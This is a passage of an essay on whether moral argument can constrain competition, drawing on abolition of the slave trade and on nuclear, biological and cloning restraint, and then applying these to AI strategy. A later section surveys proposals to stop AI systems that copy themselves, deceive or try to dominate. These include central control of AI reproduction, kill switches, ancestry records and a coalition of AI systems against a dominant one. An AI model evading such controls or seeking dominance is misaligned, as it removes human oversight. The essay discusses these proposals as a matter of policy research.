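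Blackburn's *Gunboat Abolitionism* adds a strategic motive. Parliament knew that the United States was likely to end slave imports in 1808 and did not want the Americans to take the moral credit. But a country can get moral credit for abolition only if enough people already think abolition is right, so this motive depends on the moral argument having had some success.

These interests explain when abolition passed better than they explain why Parliament was considering it. Bills had failed repeatedly since 1791, and the French Revolution had made every reform look dangerous. The public campaign began long before the sugar glut or the wartime conquests. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the trade in 1789, even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1791 and 1792, abolitionists sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of adult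 men.

Denmark and the United States gave up much less than Britain did by banning the slave trade. Denmark's trade was small, and its government expected Britain and France to abolish theirs and then press smaller countries to follow. In the United States, the enslaved population was growing without imports, and most Southern planters favoured a ban. Britain's abolition is therefore harder to explain by interest alone.

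Few historians now think that economic decline caused the abolition of 1807, though Drescher (2011), in *Antislavery Debates*, lists Ryden and Selwyn Carrington as dissenters. Mullen (2024), in *Caribbean Slavery, British Capitalism and the Industrial Revolution(s)?*, describes a "renaissance" of Williams's separate thesis that slavery was central to Britain's Industrial Revolution. That thesis could be true even if Williams was wrong about abolition. Historians still disagree about how much weight to give morality, war, short-term economics and revolts by enslaved people in explaining abolition.

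### What suppression cost

The decades after 1807 are better evidence of moral motives than the vote itself, because by then the British could see what abolition was costing them. In 1999, Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimated the economic loss at 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867:

| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
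|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

These items add up to 1.95 per cent, and they match the published total only if the exports to West Africa are left out. Most of the estimate is business Britain would have done if it had kept the slave trade, and this is the larger uncertainty because nobody can observe it. Patrols, diplomacy, courts and compensation came to only 0.14 per cent. About 5,000 British people also died, mainly of disease. Half the estimated economic loss would still be several times the 0.23 per cent of national income that rich countries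 later gave in untied development aid.

At first this sacrifice achieved little. Slave traders switched to the flags of countries whose ships the Royal Navy could not search, and between 1811 and 1850 they took an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade. In the first 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 per cent, while rival slave economies more than tripled theirs. Britain's share of the world's sugar fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850. We would expect this if competition decides which practices survive, since a country that gave up a profitable practice lost the business to countries that kept it.

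Britain changed the result by pressuring its rivals. It sought treaties that would let its navy search foreign ships and let joint courts try the crews and condemn ships equipped to carry slaves, even if none were aboard. The United States refused to allow searches until 1862. In 1850 the navy entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil finally began to enforce its own ban. Cuba followed in 1867, also under British pressure.

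Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises a newer study by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. At their peak, Britain's patrols against the slave trade took up more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet. They captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, but reduced the trade only modestly, and Brazil's ban had a much larger effect. Gwee and Tan also examined parliamentary votes on whether to end the patrols, and found that ideology explained support for them better than anything else. This is stronger evidence than politicians' speeches, because it compares how members with different views and interests voted.

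### How a minority made the government pay

Kaufmann and Pape attribute British abolition to more than growing kindness. The most committed abolitionists were Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England. Lost trade mattered little to them by comparison, because they saw slavery as part of a corrupt order that also oppressed them at home, and many feared that God would punish the whole nation for it.

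The abolitionists were never close to a majority, so they needed allies who cared less about slavery. In the years before 1807, about thirty members of the House of Commons were firmly committed to abolition, and the West Indian planters and merchants had roughly as many reliable supporters. The conservatives who usually governed wanted to look responsive to the public, and ending the slave trade threatened them less than giving more people the vote. Kaufmann and Pape call such an alliance a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, politicians trade votes on each other's favourite issues. The abolitionists agreed on little except slavery, so they couldn't trade their votes on other issues as a group and could offer only the popularity of their cause.

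After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters, and the gap between the two main parties was usually much smaller than that, so governments of both parties found it safer to keep fighting the slave trade than to stop. Many ministers may have cared mostly about staying in office, but abolition helped them do so only because many voters had moral objections to slavery. The same thing happens, on a much smaller scale, if an AI company adopts a safety measure to attract engineers who care about safety.

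The abolitionists did not win every time. In 1846 Parliament ended the tariff advantage of sugar from British colonies, which no longer used slaves. Britons then bought more slave-grown sugar from Brazil and Cuba, and the slave trade grew. When Parliament freed the slaves in British colonies, it paid £20 million to their owners and nothing to the slaves themselves.

Britain could do all this because it had the strongest navy in the world and stayed a leading power even while it lost most of its share of the sugar market. Its experience counts heavily against the strong rationalisation thesis, but it is less encouraging about competition, because Britain needed decades and a dominant navy to stop its rivals from taking over the trade.

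### Nuclear weapons

Abolition does not directly test the claim by Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize that people cannot refuse a technology with unique advantages, because the slave trade was a business, not a new technology. In a passage that Drago quotes, they consider nuclear weapons the true test because these weapons are far more powerful than any alternative and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread.

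Nobody prevented the invention of nuclear weapons, but they have spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Countries without nuclear weapons forgo the most powerful deterrent and must depend on allies or accept greater danger. Interest explains much of their restraint, because many have an American promise of protection, and others faced sanctions or doubted that a bomb would make them safer. Inspectors can check compliance fairly well because making bomb material requires large, specialised plants, but Iraq hid a weapons programme from them in the 1980s.

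The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. Interest can explain most of this too. The United States and Russia gave up little, since each can still destroy the other, and both saved money. Satellites and inspections let them check each other's numbers, but their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

There is a stronger case that moral argument helps explain why no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that the usual explanation, fear of retaliation, is not enough, because the United States also held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons, including North Vietnam and, in 1991, Iraq. She thinks a taboo had developed, and leaders had come to see these weapons as unacceptable and not just risky. In 1953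 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they somehow had to destroy this taboo, which suggests that it constrained them. If the taboo prolonged any war, soldiers and civilians suffered as a result, though nobody can say how many.

Other explanations rely less on morality. In 1967 a group of physicists advising the Pentagon concluded that nuclear weapons would be of little use in Vietnam, where the enemy offered few concentrated targets, and that using them could invite nuclear attacks on American bases. Leaders may also have worried about setting a precedent that others would follow. And the taboo may be weak among the public. In a survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, most Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike on Iranian civilians if it would save 20,000 American soldiers. Deterrence, doubts about usefulness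 and the taboo probably all contributed to this restraint. Eisenhower's frustration is the best evidence that interest alone does not explain it.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the weapons. States that complied gave up a cheap way to kill very large numbers of people. The United States gave up little, and most of the loss fell on its weapons laboratories. Its nuclear weapons already deterred attacks, biological weapons were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and a ban would discourage poorer countries from building a cheap rival to the atomic bomb. Scientists such as Matthew Meselson had pressed for the decision, but they made practical arguments as well as moral ones. Self-interest alone could probably have produced the American decision.

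The convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Inspection would be difficult because a laboratory can use much the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly to protect commercial and defence secrets.

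The Soviet programme counts against the idea that a moral norm can restrain a government that expects to cheat unnoticed. The norm had some effect, since Soviet leaders thought the programme shameful or damaging enough to hide, but a secret programme can kill as many people as an open one.

### Human cloning

Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and many countries soon banned the cloning of human babies. There is still no verified case of a cloned person. Parents who wanted a genetic copy of themselves or of a dead child gave up the chance to have one, as did clinics that might have sold the procedure. A ban is hard to enforce in advance because a small clinic could break it in private. A DNA test could later identify a clone, but only if someone suspected it and knew whose DNA to compare.

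Moral revulsion at human cloning was widespread and sincere, but self-interest could have prevented it almost as well. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. When Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. Few parents would accept those odds, and infertile couples have better options. No clinic in the United States has produced a human clone, even though Congress has never passed a ban, but the Food and Drug Administration does claim authority over attempts.

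Cloning exceptional scientists might one day give a country a large advantage. But the country would have to wait decades for the children to grow up, and it could not be sure that they would share the original scientists' talent or interests. Barnett and colleagues can therefore fairly say that cloning does not test their claim about quick and overwhelming advantages.

### Renewable energy

Drago prefers the example of renewable energy because it did not require anyone to refuse a useful technology. Governments and investors supported wind and solar power until it could compete with fossil fuels. He says renewables now provide close to half of all electricity, but that is closer to their share of generating capacity. They produce about a third of electricity.

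The subsidies worked because solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. If each doubling of total production lowers the price by 20 per cent, which is roughly the historical rate, ten doublings lower it by

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

or 89 per cent. Somebody had to buy the expensive early panels. Germany guaranteed high prices to producers of renewable electricity and passed the expense on to consumers. In 2017 the surcharge was 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a household that used 3,500 kilowatt-hours paid about €240 that year, before tax. What Germany gave up was cheaper electricity in the short term. Checking compliance was easy, because a meter records how much electricity a solar panel supplies. Once panels were cheap, countries with little interest in the climate bought them too.

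Self-interest played a part throughout. Governments wanted to import less oil and gas, and China wanted a large export industry. But concern about the climate was a major reason German voters accepted high bills for a technology that would also benefit other countries. Moral argument was most useful early on, when solar power could not have survived without help.

However, a subsidy can make a cleaner technology competitive without eliminating the dirtier one. Even with cheap renewables, the world burned more coal in 2024 than in any earlier year because demand for energy grew.

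### The problem with lists of refusals

A list like this one, which people often offer as evidence that humanity can refuse dangerous technologies, may contain mostly technologies that were easy to refuse. Suppose societies faced 100 dangerous technologies, of which 10 offered a decisive advantage and 90 a modest one, and refused 30 of the 90 but none of the 10. A historian could then collect 30 genuine refusals, although nobody had refused a technology that offered a decisive advantage.

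Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain because it was the most expensive moral campaign they could find, and they acknowledge that only one case clearly meets their definition. They can therefore use it to propose an explanation but not to test one. They suggest studying other cases, including some in which governments considered a costly moral action but did not take it. Britain's campaign shows that a country can make a large moral sacrifice for decades, though the rarity of such campaigns suggests that countries seldom do.

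When people refuse a technology, it also becomes harder to know what they gave up. Biological weapons may seem to have little military use partly because most countries stopped working on them. The record can also be biased in the other direction, because a technology abandoned very early may have left so little trace that nobody thinks to list it.

The most informative cases are those in which people knew the value of what they were giving up. The slave trade had been profitable for generations, and people had seen what an atomic bomb could do. But in both cases they were restricting something that already existed, whereas refusing advanced AI would mean a society declining to develop a technology it expected to be decisive.

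### What carries over to AI

Nuclear restraint depends partly on control of a scarce material, and the best AI chips, which only a few companies can make, are a rough equivalent. Large data centres are also hard to hide. But chips have far more civilian uses than enriched uranium, so restricting them does more economic damage. Someone who steals a trained model can also copy it at once, which nobody can do with a warhead. Inspectors who can count a company's chips may still not know what it is training on them, much as biological weapons inspectors cannot easily tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory.

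The nuclear taboo is a weaker precedent for AI. A nuclear weapon deters enemies without being used, so a country can observe the taboo and still get most of the weapon's value. An AI system is useful only when someone runs it, so a similar taboo is more plausible for particular uses than for AI in general. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That limit is clear and respecting it sacrifices little, but no equally clear line separates a safe level of general ability from a dangerous one.

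In one respect, restraint should be easier for AI than it was for the slave trade. Britain gave up income to protect people in other countries, while a dangerous AI system could also harm the people who built it. A government that took this risk seriously would have a selfish reason to slow down, just as governments have a selfish reason to avoid nuclear war. But abolitionists only had to defeat planters and merchants with a few dozen reliable votes in the Commons, whereas AI has many more customers and investors, and armies want it too.

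Britain could also press its demands with a navy that no rival could match. No country has comparable power over AI, though control of chips gives the United States some leverage. Governments could subsidise safer AI, as they did solar power, without a dominant power or inspectors. But they would need a safer kind of AI that improves with investment until buyers prefer it, and some buyers might still use the dangerous kind, as many countries still burn coal.

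## What moral reasoning can do for AI strategy if competition is strong

Britain's abolitionists had moral arguments, but they also had a bloc of voters and the strongest navy in the world. Someone who expects competition to decide which AI systems spread might conclude that AI strategists should study voters, navies and markets rather than ethics. If moral views do not affect outcomes, a year of work on how to share the benefits of AI fairly produces only a document that the winners will ignore. The document may even do harm by giving a company material for ethics washing. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI reached its own deal within hours, and a strategist who had studied only incentives could have predicted that some company would.

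### Incentives need a target

A strategist who could predict exactly how companies and states would respond to any tax, subsidy or law would still have to decide which responses to aim for. Hendrycks tells the story of a dog in Paris that got a steak in 1908 for pulling a drowning child out of the Seine. The dog rescued more children and got more steaks, until people realised that it was pushing them in. The steaks did get the dog to do more of what earned the reward, and they count as a failure only by the standard that fewer children should end up in the river.

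Economics leaves the same gap even where markets work perfectly. Hadfield and Koh recall two standard results about ideal competitive markets. The first is that such a market reaches an outcome in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. The second is that a government can in principle reach any outcome of this kind by redistributing what people own at the start. There are many such outcomes, and they can include an economy in which a few owners of AI have nearly everything as well as one in which everybody owns an equal share.

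Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that fitness and goodness are different properties. Competition has produced many good things, but anyone who claims that whatever survives is best needs a separate moral argument that fitness and goodness always coincide.

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize rely on a moral standard too. They argue first that nobody can prevent full automation, then that it is desirable, partly because it could end chronic pain. They close the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The moral argument can help them recruit only if some engineers' moral views affect where they work.

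A strategist therefore needs some moral standard, but a simple one may be enough. Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, and someone who works only on preventing it can probably ignore most of ethics. Finer moral distinctions matter when reducing one danger makes another worse. For example, central control of AI might make tyranny easier. Debunking arguments may reduce our confidence in a strategist's moral views, but they don't provide better views or remove the need for a standard.

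### How norms change what pays

In March 1928 two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed the weather warnings. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 an American appeals court held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may lag behind what reasonable care requires. After that, an owner who saved money by leaving out the radio risked paying for lost cargo. Courts will have to make similar judgements about AI developers, and arguments about what a careful developer owes to strangers can influence them. But Hand noted that radios were cheap. A court would probably hesitate to require a precaution that put a company months behind its rivals.

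Members of a profession can change the competition by refusing to work. In February 2006 California postponed the execution of Michael Morales after two anaesthetists refused to take part on ethical grounds. Their refusal had this effect because a judge had required their presence for the execution to go ahead that night. Other states have continued to execute people, sometimes with the help of doctors who ignore their profession's rules. AI engineers who refuse a project likewise achieve little if others will replace them. They would have more influence if the law required a qualified safety engineer to approve each frontier model. Buyers can also refuse, as in Ao and Wu's model, where selfish people adopt moral AI because nobody will deal with them otherwise.

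Norms can also help rivals who would both prefer restraint but don't trust each other. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on whatever option stands out, which he called a focal point. When he asked people where they would try to meet a stranger in New York, many chose Grand Central Station. A moral norm can also make one option stand out. One example is the rule that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons.

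A small increase in trust can be enough to make rivals show restraint. In the earlier example of the security dilemma, a state does best to abstain from building a military AI system only if it thinks the chance that its rival will abstain is above two thirds. A norm that raised each side's estimate from 60 to 70 per cent could therefore lead both to abstain, even if neither government cared about the norm for its own sake. Greater trust would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where restraint becomes worthwhile only if the payoffs change.

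### Where moral preference has room

Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, most hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Some on remote islands, such as the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them.

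Assadi thinks three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a defensive advantage large enough that people can ignore their competitors, as the Andamanese did. Moral preferences can also shape events for a while without any of these, because modern societies have a good deal of slack. For example, many countries can restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels without being outcompeted, although nuclear power is generally safer.

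The slack may not last. If economic growth eventually reaches a limit and population keeps rising, people could again live close to subsistence, with little to spare for anything that doesn't help them compete. Assadi adds that technology now changes too fast for competition to eliminate every practice that is inefficient at a given stage. If technology stops changing, competition will have time to eliminate them. This suggests that moral argument may have more influence now than later.

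Moral reasoning may also have more influence over decisions that people make only once. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) disputes the common objection that the effects of anything short of extinction will eventually fade. It argues that history could be unpredictable and still settle into one lasting state, as a roulette ball settles in one slot. For example, once AI can do nearly all human work, a dominant power could make a constitution permanent by training an AI to enforce it. It would store copies of the AI in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that its successors had not drifted. This would be as if Madison and Hamilton could still be consulted on the American constitution. The first division of star systems could also last indefinitely if they are easy to defend. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and a rule of first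 come, first served would favour whoever was most powerful.

Valuable, permanent decisions are hard to influence because they attract fierce competition. Robin Hanson argues in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* (Overcoming Bias) that billions of years of competition over the future produced the present world, so people who want to influence the distant future should not assume that nobody will oppose them. Moral argument probably has its best chance before rivals know who will win. In 1967, two years before anyone landed on the Moon, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bars countries from claiming it. By contrast, an ethicist is unlikely to persuade a company to hold back a finished model when a rival is a week from releasing its own.

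### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Drago, who credits the idea to Bostrom and others, gives the example of computer security, where tools for defence can be built without first building tools for attack.

This approach can work even if the determinists are right that every useful technology will arrive eventually. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in ten years and the defence against it in thirteen, and that each year without the defence carries a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe. Over the three years, the total risk is

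1 − 0.96³ = 0.115

or 11.5 per cent. If researchers bring the defence forward by two years, there is only one dangerous year, and the risk falls to 4 per cent. Nobody has had to give up the dangerous technology or delay it.

Drago's historical examples show that deliberate effort can change the order in which technologies are developed, but they are weaker evidence that moral argument can. The United States put people on the Moon well before there was any commercial reason to, but rivalry with the Soviet Union was a large part of the motive. He also cites the AI industry as an example. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars in pledges from donors who expected no return, and it helped advance the technology long before it was profitable. Its founders said they wanted AI to benefit humanity, but they also helped start the race that many safety researchers now want to slow. Moral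 motives can therefore change the order for the worse.

For AI, Drago recommends models that serve individual users, cheap models that small groups can run themselves, and narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But it is often hard to know in advance which technologies are protective. AI that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and cheaper small models help criminals as well as small businesses.

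### What selection theorists would do about selection

The writers who warn most strongly about selection also recommend ways to resist it. Hendrycks would have AI systems consult a simulated "moral parliament". If people thought there was a 40 per cent chance that utilitarianism was correct, it would get 40 per cent of the delegates, who would bargain with delegates from other moral theories. He also suggests an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions. His third proposal is a "Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems that would act against any system that tried to dominate. The coalition would fail if one system were stronger than the rest combined, and the result would be disastrous if it turned on humans.

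Müller, Steels and Szathmáry concentrate on reproduction. Their abstract, as The Living Library reprints it, proposes restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want human control of AI reproduction to be centralised, "absolute and complete". An earlier paper, *Robot Evolution*, similarly suggested that a central facility should build all new robots, limit their number, test them before release, and have a kill switch.

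Rana and Singh think regulators first need a way to recognise an AI system that could evolve. Regulators would check whether the system can create copies, whether changes to its prompts, memory or tools persist, how those changes arise, what selects among the variants, and what the system can reach outside its own environment. Developers would keep records of each system's ancestry, and no system could acquire cloud computing on its own.

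| Remedy | What it would change | Who has to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral parliament or artificial conscience | AI systems would pass up some profitable but harmful actions. | Developers, even if rivals do not |
| Coalition of AI systems | Systems that tried to dominate would meet joint resistance. | Developers and governments, before a dominant system exists |
| Central control of reproduction | Only approved systems could multiply. | Governments, including rival ones |
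| Ancestry records and release rules | Regulators could stop a system before it began to evolve. | Legislators and regulators |

All of these remedies require somebody with the power to choose. Hendrycks, like Müller and his co-authors, can consistently propose them if he thinks that competition will settle the outcome unless people coordinate. But the remedies are subject to the pressures they are meant to counter. Hendrycks admits that evolution may find ways around artificial constraints, and nobody can have absolute control over the reproduction of models whose weights anyone can already download.

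Evolutionary theory alone does not justify the remedies either. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further and say that policy should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. That is a moral view about how to treat uncertainty, and someone who gave more weight to the cures AI might bring could reject it while accepting all of their biology. Their proposal also conflicts with Drago's, because he wants many small groups to run their own models and they want AI reproduction under central control. Choosing between them requires judging whether runaway AI or concentrated power would be worse, and estimating how likely each is.

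Assadi shares Carlsmith's worry that a central authority could become totalitarian, and thinks coordination between states may be more promising than a world government.

### A small chance of changing the outcome

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that moral argument changes nothing about AI, and a 10 per cent chance that it raises the probability of a good outcome by two percentage points. The expected shift is

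0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points

If competition settles everything, the outcome is the same whether or not anyone argues, so that possibility shouldn't affect whether we argue, however likely it is. If its probability rose from 90 to 95 per cent, arguing would be worth half as much, but silence would still be no better. This reasoning doesn't make moral argument any more likely to succeed, so a government that supports moral argument on these grounds should still prepare for the 90 per cent chance that it fails.

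A shift of two points might come from a change in one of Assadi's three conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80 per cent chance of no world government, a 70 per cent chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 60 per cent chance of no strong defensive advantage if there is neither. The chance that all three conditions fail is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34 per cent. If moral argument lowered the chance of no strong coordination to 65 per cent, the overall chance would drop to about 31 per cent, a change of 2.4 points. The calculation assumes that any one of the conditions would be enough.

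Suppose the people making moral arguments could instead develop a technical safety method that raised the probability of a good outcome by half a point in every case. That work would be worth 0.5 points, against 0.2 for moral argument. The 90 per cent of cases in which argument makes no difference now affect the comparison, because the technical work would help in those cases too. Argument would be the better use of their time only if it had more than a 25 per cent chance of mattering. This is the most reasonable version of the advice to study incentives instead of ethics. It depends on how many people already do each kind of work, since the first few ethicists in a field may contribute more than one more engineer added to a thousand.

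Moral argument can also persuade people of the wrong thing. Suppose that where argument matters, there is a 40 per cent chance that people adopt a bad framework, which lowers the probability of a good outcome by two points instead of raising it. The expected shift falls to

0.1 × (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2) = 0.04 points

If a bad framework were more likely than a good one, it would be better to say nothing.

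Assadi suspects that competition is not very tractable, meaning that even the best reasonable effort would do little to reduce the risk. If we worry about competition because we think decision-makers have little influence over history, we should also doubt our own influence. So someone who thinks competition almost entirely decides which AI systems are built can't easily also expect argument to achieve much. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* accepts that the case for trying to improve the future depends on how compelling the concrete actions are. A proposal for a particular liability rule is much easier to assess on that basis than a general appeal to responsibility.

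### Principles for people who will not all comply

Some philosophers think political principles should take conflict and disobedience into account from the start. Bernard Williams and Raymond Geuss called this approach realism. It concerns how to do political philosophy, whereas Waltz's realism is a theory of why states compete. Williams's essay collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) argues that the first political question is how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions for cooperation. A government that secures order by terrorising people creates the kind of insecurity it was supposed to end, so it owes a justification to everyone it rules. People's acceptance of the justification does not count if the government's own power produced it. Under that test, an AI company could not justify its influence by citing approval that its own chatbot had persuaded people to give.

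Geuss was more suspicious of moral theory. In *Philosophy and Real Politics* (2008), he wanted political philosophers to ask who does what to whom, and for whose benefit. He also stressed timing and priorities, because political actors have to choose one thing over another at a particular moment. A company may list safety, fairness and openness as its AI principles without saying which gives way when they conflict, or who decides.

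John Rawls distinguished ideal theory, which works out principles on the assumption that nearly everyone will comply with them, from non-ideal theory, which asks what to do when many won't. He wanted the policies of non-ideal theory to be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work. A good rule for a cooperative world can do harm in a competitive one. For example, if every AI developer took full precautions, each could safely publish how capable its models were. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a close race, the same openness can tempt developers to take fewer precautions.

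A moral framework fit for competition would therefore compare outcomes that people might actually get, including bad ones. It would have to settle whether a company should prefer losing to a careful rival over winning with a more dangerous system. It would separate the duties a company keeps whatever its rivals do from those that depend on the rivals' conduct. It would also name an outsider to judge whether those conditions hold, because a company that decides for itself whether it has enough of a lead to slow down can always decide that it doesn't. The framework would include estimates of how far each duty would set the company back and how much of a setback the company could absorb. It would commit the company to supporting laws that would make the duties easier to keep, and specify when the company should leave the race. Its reasons would have to be acceptable to people exposed to the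 risk, even if they never bought the product.

This approach can easily become an excuse, since the people who decide what is politically possible may benefit from deciding that little is possible. The philosopher David Estlund has argued that people can have a duty to do something even if they are unwilling to do it. Abolishing the slave trade looked hopeless for years before Parliament voted for it. A framework should therefore list the duties it sets aside as unrealistic, so that people can demand that they be met when competition eases.
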